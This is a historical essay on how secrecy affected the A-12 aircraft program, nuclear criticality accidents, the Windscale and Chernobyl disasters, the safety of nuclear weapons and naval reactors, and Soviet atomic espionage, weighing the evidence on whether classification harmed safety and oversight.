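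The contract made these problems a greater financial risk for the companies. It set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The companies would pay 60% of any cost between the two figures and everything above the ceiling. Such a contract gives the government a predictable price when the work is well understood, but nobody had built a stealth aircraft for a carrier before.

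The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, written to defend the cancellation in court, says the companies offered a price 7.5% below their own cost estimate because they hoped to win later orders for hundreds of aircraft. Northrop's team had bid about 12% more. Before the winners signed, the Navy warned them that they were underestimating the weight by thousands of pounds. They rejected the warning, but had confirmed it themselves by June 1988. The brief is partisan, but it cites the companies' own records on both points.

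### Bad news that did not travel upward

Wayne Abba worked in the Pentagon office that normally checked the costs of large contracts. He writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) that his office couldn't check the A-12's costs because the program was classified. The Navy's program manager sent cost reports to the Pentagon every quarter, but staff there kept them under special access rules.

Gary Christle, who ran Abba's office, first saw the reports on March 26, 1990, more than two years after the Navy signed the contract. Within a day or two, he concluded that the companies would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. This is the clearest evidence that restricting access did harm, because the data already existed and Christle understood them almost as soon as he saw them.

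But several people had seen trouble before Christle did, and officials did little with his warning. The table draws on the magazine's account and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst estimated a cost as much as $200 million over the ceiling | The program manager gave his superiors a lower figure |
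| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay | The comptroller withdrew the draft after senior officials disagreed |
| March–April 1990 | Christle projected an overrun of at least $1 billion | His superiors mentioned it to Cheney without stressing it, and Cheney told Congress on April 26 that the program was sound |
| May 1990 | The companies told the program manager that they would very likely exceed the ceiling | An admiral kept this from the Navy's head of acquisition |
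| June 1, 1990 | The companies formally reported a delay and an overrun they couldn't absorb | The Navy had ordered six production aircraft the day before, for $1.2 billion |

John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, respected Christle but called him "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the companies. Christle was new to the program partly because it was secret. If his office had been reviewing it since 1988, his estimate would have been the latest in a series and much harder to dismiss.

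The admiral had a more ordinary motive for keeping quiet. He told the program manager that he wouldn't take a problem to the acquisition chief "without a solution", because he might not like the one the chief gave him. The companies also had reason to keep quiet, since the government would reduce its payments if anyone projected an overrun. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid the companies by $227 million because they hadn't used their own higher cost estimates.

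The Navy's internal inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, reported in November 1990 that existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. The companies' accounting systems worked and analysts read the trends correctly, but managers didn't act on the results. Abba, whose boss drafted the inquiry's recommendations on cost control, says one was to fix any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused.

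Investigators and officials also blamed excessive secrecy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. People on the program had stopped using standard reporting procedures and passed on information by word of mouth, and secrecy had kept Cheney's and the Navy secretary's staff away.

Security rules could also put a contractor in charge of its overseers' work. In January 1990, Pentagon cost analysts visiting the General Dynamics plant had to hand in their notes before leaving so that the company could arrange a security review. One set disappeared, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General found no breach of the rules but objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control of such notes.

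### What the builders didn't know about stealth

After the A-12 was cancelled, the companies argued in court that the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. Lockheed had built the F-117 and Northrop was building the B-2, both under special access rules. If information from those programs would have prevented mistakes on the A-12, secrecy harmed the design as well as the oversight.

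The government replied that the companies had claimed "real world experience" with stealth when they bid. General Dynamics had worked on a stealth design since the mid-1970s and had hired Lockheed as a subcontractor to fill gaps. When the program got into trouble in 1990, the companies asked for more time, more money and looser specifications, but didn't complain about access to other programs. The Navy had told them what it knew about weight, at least, and they hadn't listened.

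These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't settle the matter. The companies might not have known what to ask for, and hiring Lockheed didn't entitle them to everything it had learned on the F-117. The two companies were also on rival teams for a new Air Force fighter, and a Pentagon analyst thought each had withheld technology from the other that could have helped the A-12. Declassifying the program wouldn't have ended that commercial secrecy.

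The courts never decided who was right. According to the Supreme Court's May 2011 opinion, published by FindLaw, the government let ten members of the companies' legal team see secret material on the F-117 and the B-2. Then a former Navy official revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to know, and copies of his testimony circulated for a month before anyone noticed. The Air Force warned that even innocuous questions could expose more, and the trial judge ended that part of the case. He thought both sides could make a persuasive argument, but that any ruling "would be a sham" without the hidden facts.

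The case went on for more than two decades before the two sides settled in 2014. In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States of America*, Hodges (2007) upheld the cancellation because the companies had no reasonable chance of delivering on time. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that neither side could collect from the other if secrecy prevented a fair hearing of a plausible defense. That left the government without the $1.35 billion it wanted back and the companies without the $1.2 billion an earlier judgment had awarded them.

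### Secrecy, price and weight

The A-12 would probably have been in serious trouble even without secrecy. The companies had underpriced a very difficult aircraft, and by June 1988 they knew it was too heavy. Better oversight could have revealed these problems sooner, but it couldn't have made the aircraft lighter or the contract affordable.

Secrecy probably made the failure more expensive. Suppose Christle had seen the data in July 1989, when the Navy's own analyst noticed the overrun, and officials had stopped the program eight months earlier than they did. At the $120 million to $150 million a month that the companies were spending by late 1990, that would have saved roughly $1 billion. This estimate may overstate the cost of secrecy, because it assumes that Betti would have believed Christle. But it leaves out any time the companies lost rediscovering things that Lockheed and Northrop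 already knew, which nobody outside the classified programs can estimate.

The government had spent $2.7 billion on the contract and in return owned the results of six design and management reviews and a large collection of technical data, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.

### Special access programs as a group

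One fast success and one expensive failure are too few to show how special access programs usually perform. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992), the public summary of a classified report, found that these programs had cost increases, delays and performance problems similar to those of ordinary weapons programs. The Pentagon monitored the secret programs less well, with weaker controls on contracts, poorer internal communication and worse records. The programs often didn't follow Pentagon purchasing rules strictly, partly because it was unclear which rules applied to them.

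If the exemptions from ordinary rules and reviews that come with secrecy usually saved a lot of time, the secret programs should have had fewer delays. The exemptions might still have helped if the secret programs were attempting harder projects, but the public summary has no figures or list of programs, so outsiders can't check this. The comparison also measures delays against each program's own schedule, so a secret program could run late and still be faster than an open one.

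Oversight had begun to improve before the A-12 collapsed. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that more organizations were reviewing secret programs, but that some had trouble getting access in time. It also found that the Air Force and Navy hadn't fully complied with reporting rules. By 1992 GAO judged that Congress was getting adequate information. The changes came too late to help Christle, who was still waiting for access ten months after the 1989 report.

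Overseers can still struggle to get information. In June 2026 GAO reported that the civilian office overseeing US special operations forces wasn't getting the information it needed to monitor their purchases. Of nine programs GAO examined, one reported higher costs and most reported delays. GAO didn't choose these programs for their secrecy, so they are weak evidence on whether special access causes delay. The Defense Science Board went further in 1970, judging that special access impedes difficult programs.

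## Accident records: what secrecy did to safety knowledge

Accident records can test Bostrom's suspicion that secrecy harms safety more than performance, because they often show who knew of a danger and who didn't. But an accident in a secret program doesn't prove that secrecy was to blame. Sometimes nobody had discovered the hazard, and sometimes managers ignored a warning. Many accidents also had causes that would have been dangerous in an open program, such as poor design or a rush to meet production targets.

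### Oak Ridge, 1944

A uranium bomb needs many kilograms of uranium-235. In water, less than one kilogram can be enough to start a chain reaction, because the hydrogen in water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. The shape of the container also matters, because more neutrons escape from a narrow pipe than from a wide drum. An accidental chain reaction, called a criticality accident, releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it doesn't explode like a bomb.

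In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the Los Alamos physicist Richard Feynman describes how secrecy nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They didn't know that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction, and the people handling the uranium solutions didn't know what the uranium was for. When Feynman's colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant, he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. The workers told him they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way.

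Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. Oppenheimer had told him that if the officers objected, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff had the full facts. The officers gave way, Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers changed their plans.

In 1945 Harold Urey gave Congress an account similar to Feynman's, but J. M. Googin said the staff had already known of the danger. They could both be right if some chemists knew and the workers moving the containers didn't. Feynman was also retelling a favorite story decades later, so his details may be unreliable. Either way, Oak Ridge is the clearest case of compartmentalization keeping a safety warning from people who needed it. The Army had deliberately withheld the reason for caution, and one visit was enough to correct the problem.

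### Chain reactions in American and Soviet plants

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidental chain reactions. Of these, 38 happened in experiments or research reactors, where people deliberately worked close to the conditions for a chain reaction. The other 22 happened in plants that processed uranium or plutonium, where those conditions were supposed to be kept well out of reach.

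| Years | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–57 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958–64 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1965–70 | 3 | 0 | 1 (Britain) |
| 1971–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 (Japan) |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 2 |

The American and Soviet totals aren't directly comparable, because the table doesn't adjust for how much material each country processed. The Soviet figures also depend on what the plants recorded and disclosed.

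Los Alamos published the American accidents in 1967, in the first edition of this review. Russian specialists only began discussing theirs with Los Alamos in the 1990s, and the details appeared in the 2000 edition, 47 years after the first of them. Much of the information came from late-night telephone calls and long evenings at the American authors' homes. Gennadiy Starodubtsev, from the Mayak plutonium complex in the Urals, sat through two sessions of questions, each in return for a meal, because he wanted a complete account of Mayak's seven accidents.

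Mayak's first three accidents show how little the plant's workers knew. On March 15, 1953, two operators emptied two vessels of plutonium solution into a third, which their log listed as empty but which already held five liters. The liquid foamed and grew hot, so they moved it back, diluted it and finished their shift. Nobody had trained them in criticality safety, and they didn't report what had happened. One of them became ill two days later and eventually lost both legs.

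The plant's safety rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required certain vessels to stay empty. The staff were breaking both rules before the shift began. They might have taken the rules more seriously if they had known that about 800 grams in the wrong vessel could start a chain reaction.

In April 1957 uranium built up unnoticed in another Mayak vessel and started a chain reaction. The reaction threw some of the material out of the equipment, and the operator gathered it up by hand and put it back. He died twelve days later. Four years after the first accident, in 1953, Mayak still hadn't trained these operators or given them an alarm. Its managers had investigated that accident themselves, so national secrecy can't explain why they didn't warn their own staff.

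Secrecy between countries may have contributed to the third accident. After the 1957 death, Mayak began experiments to measure how much uranium solution its vessels could safely hold, because the Soviet Union had no results that directly applied. American laboratories had been experimenting with similar solutions since at least 1951, but the first collections of data appeared only in the late 1950s. On January 2, 1958, the Mayak team got tired of draining a vessel into small bottles, and three of them picked it up to pour out the rest. Moving the vessel changed the shape of the liquid, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, which started a chain reaction. All three died within a week. Better data alone might not have saved them, because they were specialists who had broken their own procedure.

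Mayak had therefore had three accidents and four deaths before the first American plant accident, at Oak Ridge in June 1958. By the summer of 1964, American plants had had six accidents. Their managers might have paid more attention to the danger if they had known about the accidents at Mayak. But the Americans already knew the physics, and they had published a national safety guide in 1957.

The Oak Ridge accident was mostly a failure to pass information between shifts. Uranium solution had leaked through a valve into pipes and vessels that workers were about to test with water. A night supervisor had noticed the leak but didn't mention it in the log, and people later disagreed about whether he told his replacement. The solution ended up in a drum, where the chain reaction started. Seven workers received significant doses of radiation.

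McLaughlin and colleagues find similar causes in both countries. Plants used large vessels because these were better for production, operators improvised, and managers didn't watch how people did the work. A commercial plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, had an accident 131 days after it opened, before regulators had visited. None of the 22 plant accidents involved unknown physics or a specialist's faulty calculation. The necessary knowledge existed, but it often hadn't reached the people handling the material.

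An accident at Mayak shows that fear of punishment can have the same effect as secrecy. On December 10, 1968, a shift supervisor tried to correct an excess of plutonium in a tank before his managers found out. An operator poured some of the plutonium solution into an unsuitable vessel and started a chain reaction, and everyone evacuated. The supervisor then tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back in and caused a second chain reaction. He died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that managers encourage people to report their own mistakes, which a plant can do whether or not its work is classified.

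The accident rate in both the Soviet Union and the United States fell about tenfold after the mid-1960s. The Soviet plants achieved this while keeping their accidents secret, and by 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of their vessels with ones of safer shapes. The Americans published reports of their accidents and improved faster, with no plant accidents between 1965 and 1977, but they also hired more specialists and bought better equipment. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* lists shared lessons as one of several reasons for the general decline.

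Publication didn't prevent every repetition. Plutonium plants use oily solvents that float on water and can pull plutonium out of it. A layer of solvent was involved in a fatal accident at Los Alamos in December 1958, which the 1967 review described. At Windscale in northwest England, about 40 liters of solvent became trapped in a vessel and collected plutonium from each passing batch for months, perhaps two years, before a chain reaction started in August 1970. A deep bend in the pipe, which engineers considered a safety feature, had trapped the solvent. The engineers could have read about the Los Alamos accident, but the equipment was different enough that they might not have seen the connection.

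### The Windscale fire, 1957

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its first atomic bomb. Each was a huge stack of graphite that held uranium in horizontal channels, and fans blew air through the channels to cool it. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the damaged graphite stores energy that it can later release as sudden heat. To release this energy safely, the operators periodically warmed the reactor so that the atoms could move back into place.

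In October 1957, during the eighth of these operations, the uranium caught fire and burned for two days. An inquiry led by the weapons scientist William Penney concluded that the operators had heated the reactor a second time too soon and too quickly. The temperatures they saw seemed to be falling, but parts of the reactor were still getting hotter.

The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) recounts that Britain started its own nuclear program after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American cooperation. The Americans already knew about damage to graphite, which Eugene Wigner had predicted during the war. Carl Nyerscough, who managed the building that housed the burned reactor, told the environmental group Bellona that the British might have avoided some basic misunderstandings if they had known more about the American reactors at Hanford. He said this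 long after the fire and didn't specify which facts would have helped.

American help would probably have mattered most when the British were designing the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on the historian Lorna Arnold's book about the accident, says the British built the reactor before they knew about the stored energy, so it had too few instruments for controlling the release. But Hanford's reactors were water-cooled, so the British couldn't simply have copied its procedures.

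By 1957 ignorance of stored energy was a weaker excuse, because the operators had already released it seven times. Their managers had given them no detailed written procedure for this tricky operation, only a memo of fewer than a hundred words. Better instruments and instructions would have helped even without American secrets. The 1946 cutoff therefore helps explain why Britain had an unsuitable reactor, but not why its managers ran it so casually.

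Some safety information did cross the Atlantic after 1946. In 1947 a young scientist, Terence Price, calculated what would happen if the reactor caught fire and spread radioactive material through its chimney. The head of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, then visited the United States and came back convinced that the chimneys needed filters. The chimneys were already well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top. An open conversation with the Americans seems to have revived Price's warning after a manager at home had dismissed it, though the filters didn't prevent two major releases of radioactivity in 1957.

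The government kept Penney's full report on the fire secret, although Britain's Atomic Energy Authority wanted to publish it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared its criticisms would damage public confidence and a new nuclear agreement with the United States. Even Christopher Hinton, who had overseen the construction of Windscale and now ran the electricity industry, didn't get a copy. The public version summarized the technical findings fairly well but partly blamed the staff's judgment for the accident. Arnold thought this was unfair to people who had inherited a dangerous reactor and fought the fire bravely. In *No stranger to fall-out* (Times Higher Education), she says the most harmful thing to do is to hush things up and avoid a debate.

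Although Britain withheld the report, it reorganized its nuclear safety work and created an independent inspectorate. The inspectorate hired Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the reactors during the fire. The secrecy probably did the most harm to the staff's reputations and to public trust. Quist similarly writes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that the American Atomic Energy Commission probably lost much of its credibility through unnecessary secrecy about fallout from bomb tests.

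### What Chernobyl's operators had been told

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had two dangerous flaws. One was that, in some conditions, the chain reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The extra heat then made more steam.

The other flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow the reaction. Each rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully raised, water filled the space beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower part of the reactor could briefly speed up. Pressing the emergency stop button could therefore increase the power. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

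Both flaws were worse when the operators had raised nearly all the rods. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the reactor. According to a calculation made after the accident, the equivalent of eight remained just over a minute before the operators pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40 a.m. Alarms showed the power surging three seconds later.

Soviet specialists had seen signs of both flaws. A reactor of the same type was damaged at Leningrad in November 1975. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a government commission set up afterward understood that the reactor's design was at fault. In 1976 it recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system. A later Soviet commission wrote that nobody told those in charge of operating such reactors the real causes. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a reassessment by experts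 advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes that commission's report as an annex and agrees that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

After Leningrad, officials added the 15-rod minimum to the regulations without giving operators the full reason for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought it was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread across the reactor. Dyatlov was defending himself, since he had supervised the test that led to the explosion, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the operators didn't know that raising too many rods made the reactor unstable. The operators also couldn't easily check the number, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

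The warning about the emergency button reached more people. Specialists discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The chief designer told all the plants with such reactors about it and said he would limit how many rods operators could fully raise. He never imposed the limit, and the plants didn't add his recommendations to their instructions. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

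Secrecy therefore explains the failure to learn from Leningrad better than it explains the failure to act on Ignalina. The IAEA's advisers blame poor communication between organizations and don't name classification as the cause. Leningrad and Chernobyl belonged to different ministries, which may have kept them from sharing information even without secrecy rules. But the blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* quotes a claim that officials treated at least thirteen earlier power-reactor accidents as state secrets and hid them even from plant managers. The post doesn't name the documents behind this claim, though the claim fits what the Soviet commission wrote about Leningrad.

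The designers also knowingly accepted risks. The Soviet commission found that they had judged the emergency system largely by how well it kept electricity flowing, not by whether it could stop the reactor safely. The fourth reactor began operating in December 1983, before anyone had shown that its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The operators were testing this when the accident happened. The Soviet Union had also ignored publicly available lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Less secrecy might have given the operators a chance to prevent the accident, but it wouldn't have made their superiors fix the reactor.

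Within six weeks of the explosion, officials announced several of the main fixes, including keeping more rods in the reactor. This suggests that the earlier delay was due more to priorities than to missing knowledge.

Soviet officials also hid the control-rod flaw from foreign experts at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, where they blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's advisers accepted much of this account. Western analysts worked out that the rods might have added to the surge, and Soviet experts acknowledged this in 1987. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers shifted more of the blame to the design, though they still thought the operators had made serious mistakes, such as changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power.

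### Safety devices in nuclear weapons

American weapons laboratories improved safety almost entirely in secret. Crews could keep the nuclear core of an early atomic bomb separate and insert it shortly before use. In the 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so a crash or fire could set off the ordinary explosives around the plutonium. They then tried to make weapons "one-point safe". Under the standard the government adopted in 1968, if the explosive went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT could be no higher than one in a million.

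Scientists couldn't establish by calculation alone whether some weapons were safe. During a pause in nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961, Los Alamos secretly checked them with small explosive experiments that used too little nuclear material for a significant nuclear explosion. Secrecy may have helped, because public knowledge of the experiments could have caused a political fight over whether they broke the test pause. But the cleared scientists had found the problem and wanted to solve it, so they didn't need outsiders to point it out.

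Accidental electrical signals were another danger. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones was a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. He concluded in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public couldn't read the memo until 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

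Sandia solved the problem by isolating the parts that set off a weapon behind barriers that block stray electricity. Switches called strong links let power through only when they receive a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts, called weak links, are designed to fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can make the strong links fail.

The first weapons with Sandia's electrical system entered service in 1977. In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole arsenal. They found that only about half the weapons had it. About a quarter had a newer explosive that was much harder to set off by accident. Improved computer models also showed that some weapons were more likely to explode by accident than experts had believed.

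The safety fix took more than thirteen years to reach the whole arsenal, even though the engineers and the officers who could order the changes all had clearances. Sandia engineers had been pressing for safer weapons since the 1970s, but replacing weapons was expensive, and the military services had other uses for the money. Secrecy did reduce the pressure on the services, since few people in Congress and almost nobody outside the government knew enough to object. Insiders had known for years that one type of missile was risky, but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off bombers on alert only in 1990, after laboratory directors raised their concerns with Congress and newspapers reported them.

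No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That is a real achievement, but Goldsboro shows that luck contributed to it.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work on designing an atomic bomb. Edward Teller wondered whether the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air. If fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Ord, writing on the lessons of the bomb project, counts this as a possible existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or ruin its future.

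Hans Bethe, who had explained how fusion powers the stars, checked the idea and found the danger negligible because the hot gas would radiate energy away faster than nitrogen fusion could replace it. Oppenheimer still thought the question serious enough to discuss in person with Arthur Compton, who ran the work in Chicago. The project went ahead while its physicists kept refining the calculations.

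Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They made assumptions that favored a runaway reaction and still found that it would lose energy faster than it produced it. But they finished this version in August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test. They also called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

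The reviewers all came from inside the project, so the test didn't need approval from anyone independent of it. A public review might not have been much better in this case, because most of the leading experts already worked on the project. Bethe was probably the best person in the world to check Teller's idea. He and Oppenheimer also had a personal reason to avoid a mistake, since it would have killed them too.

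A better reason for worry is that some of the same laboratory's later calculations were wrong. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It yielded about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what scientists had expected. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced a great deal of extra fuel. Fallout harmed people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The error shows that a skilled, secretive group could overlook a nuclear reaction with very large consequences, though it doesn't show that the atmospheric calculation was unreliable, since that conclusion rested on different physics.

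### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has kept its submarine reactor designs secret since the 1950s, and has operated the reactors for thousands of reactor-years without what it counts as a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, but doesn't blame either loss on a damaged reactor. However, an automatic reactor shutdown may have left the *Thresher* without the power to surface, so its reactor may have contributed to the crew's deaths even if it wasn't damaged.

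The Soviet navy was also secretive and had a much worse record. In 1961 the submarine *K-19* lost cooling to a reactor that had no proper backup system. Eight men died of radiation within weeks of improvising one. In 1985 workers refueling another submarine near Vladivostok accidentally raised its control rods, causing an explosion that killed ten people. The contrast suggests that how a navy runs its reactors matters more than whether it keeps their designs secret.

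Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the American program for more than thirty years. His positions in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission gave him authority over reactors from design to disposal. This dual role also made it hard for people to pass responsibility to another office, which they could do at Windscale and Chernobyl. He interviewed officer candidates himself and insisted that operators understand the physics of their reactors. They practiced on working reactors on land before going to sea. Crews had to report even small problems to his headquarters so that other crews could learn from them.

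Classification in the naval reactor program therefore worked differently from the secrecy at Oak Ridge in 1944. Rickover kept information from outsiders, but he made sure that cleared operators knew why their procedures mattered. The Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety committee, which was outside the Navy and also advised on civilian power plants, examined naval designs. By contrast, the IAEA's advisers found that Chernobyl had no independent regulator strong enough to resist pressure for production.

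Rickover also had money, political support and a long tenure, which few managers get. And submarine crews live beside their reactors, so they have a strong reason to report faults. The US Army, which was less secretive about its small reactors, had an accident in Idaho in January 1961 that killed three men when one of them raised a control rod too far. The design allowed a single rod to cause a runaway reaction, and better access to information would not have removed that danger.

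Outsiders still depend on the Navy for most of what they know about its smaller incidents. A serious release would be harder to hide, because Navy ships regularly visit foreign ports where other governments can measure radioactivity in the water.

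## How long secrets lasted: espionage, independent discovery and official reviews

The main argument for secrecy, despite its drawbacks, is that it slows rivals down. The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case, because historians know a good deal about what Soviet spies sent home and what Soviet physicists had already worked out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the United States.

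### What Soviet spies learned

Ord lists the main secrets that the Soviets obtained. The last column gives the approximate age of each secret when they got it.

| Date | What the Soviets learned | Source | Age of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of the British MAUD report, which found a bomb feasible | John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary | 2 months |
| March 1943 | Reactors would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb | Possibly the physicist Klaus Fuchs | Nearly 3 years |
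| March 1945 | Implosion might be useful | Unknown | Less than a year after Los Alamos switched to it |
| September 1945 | How explosive charges focused the blast inward | David Greenglass, a Los Alamos machinist | 2 months after the first test |
| October 1945 | A very detailed design of the implosion bomb | Fuchs | 3 months after the first test |

The MAUD summary reached Moscow at about the time American scientists first heard of the report. Ord thinks key ideas typically leaked within two months to two years, though by his own dates the plutonium idea took longer. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, head of the Soviet program, wrote that the latest batch of documents he had received came to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet estimate put the eventual total at 10,000 pages.

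The number of American leak investigations is a poor guide to how well the atomic bomb project kept its important secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports, citing the project's official history, that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The investigations did not expose Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos until August 1946.

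Stricter compartments might have limited what Fuchs could collect, but they wouldn't have stopped Greenglass, who described the parts he was helping to make. Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money, so investigators looking for unexplained wealth would have found little. The recruiters appealed instead to the "good of the world", and until 1945 they were asking on behalf of an ally.

### How much time the spying saved

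Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, according to Ord. Richard Rhodes, who wrote histories of both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, favors two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943 when they might otherwise have learned about it in August 1945. Two years may be an overestimate. American, German and British physicists each thought of the plutonium bomb independently within about a year of one another, so the Soviets could well have done so before 1945.

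Soviet physicists worked out other things for themselves. In December 1941 the physicist Georgii Flerov gave a talk in Kazan on chain reactions with fast neutrons, the idea the Americans had missed. The following spring he sent Kurchatov a scheme for a bomb that would slam together two hemispheres of uranium-235, and calculated how fast they had to move. Flerov was in the army at the time and is unlikely to have seen the stolen British summary.

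One hint, by contrast, made a large difference to Soviet work on reactors. The physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which they concluded would need enriched uranium. Once they learned in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator.

Stolen information didn't get Soviet scientists the money they needed to use it. *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) describes how intelligence reports in 1941 changed the Kremlin's view of whether anyone could build a bomb soon. But Stalin didn't order uranium work to resume until September 1942, a year after Cairncross's report. Even then the program stayed small, and Kurchatov wrote to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria pleading for more support (Wilson Center).

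The Soviets also lacked uranium. Kurchatov thought the uranium they seized in Germany had brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. Although the first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design, Flerov's group still had to make dangerous measurements in June 1949, two months before the test, to determine how much plutonium it needed.

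Britain, by comparison, had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they came home with years of legitimate experience. The Americans ended cooperation in 1946, and Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952. Rhodes estimates that without any spies the Soviets would have tested theirs in about 1951, still ahead of Britain. Knowing how to build a bomb clearly helped, but both countries spent most of the intervening years building reactors and factories.

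### Clues from the secrecy itself

A rival can learn from secrecy itself. Ord, following Rhodes, writes that the Soviets realized in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because prominent scientists' names were disappearing from the journals. That date looks too early, since *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) shows that American physicists had no effective system for withholding papers until that summer. According to the biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, the Soviet physicist noticed the gap in the journals after he joined the army in 1941 and wrote letters about it in 1941 and 1942. The Nuclear Museum dates his letters to Kurchatov and Stalin to 1942.

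By then Soviet spies had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, so Flerov probably confirmed a suspicion more than he created one. Sergei Kaftanov, the Soviet official in charge of wartime science, later recalled the letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a program. People without Flerov's expertise could also see that something had changed. TIME reported that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that *The Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to keep the change from being noticed.

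The Smyth Report gave the Soviets another clue. General Groves expected scientists to start talking once the war ended, so he commissioned a public history of the bomb project to set out what they could and couldn't discuss. The Army released it on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described how the Americans had separated uranium and made plutonium, but left out implosion.

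The first edition also included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb so many neutrons that they can shut a reactor down. Poisoning had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Officials removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published that September. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the omission and realized that the problem mattered. Their Russian translation followed the Princeton edition, except that it restored the sentence. The rest of the report did the Soviets little good because spies had already told them most of it, though it helped them check which of the spies' reports were reliable. A country without spies would have gained much more from it.

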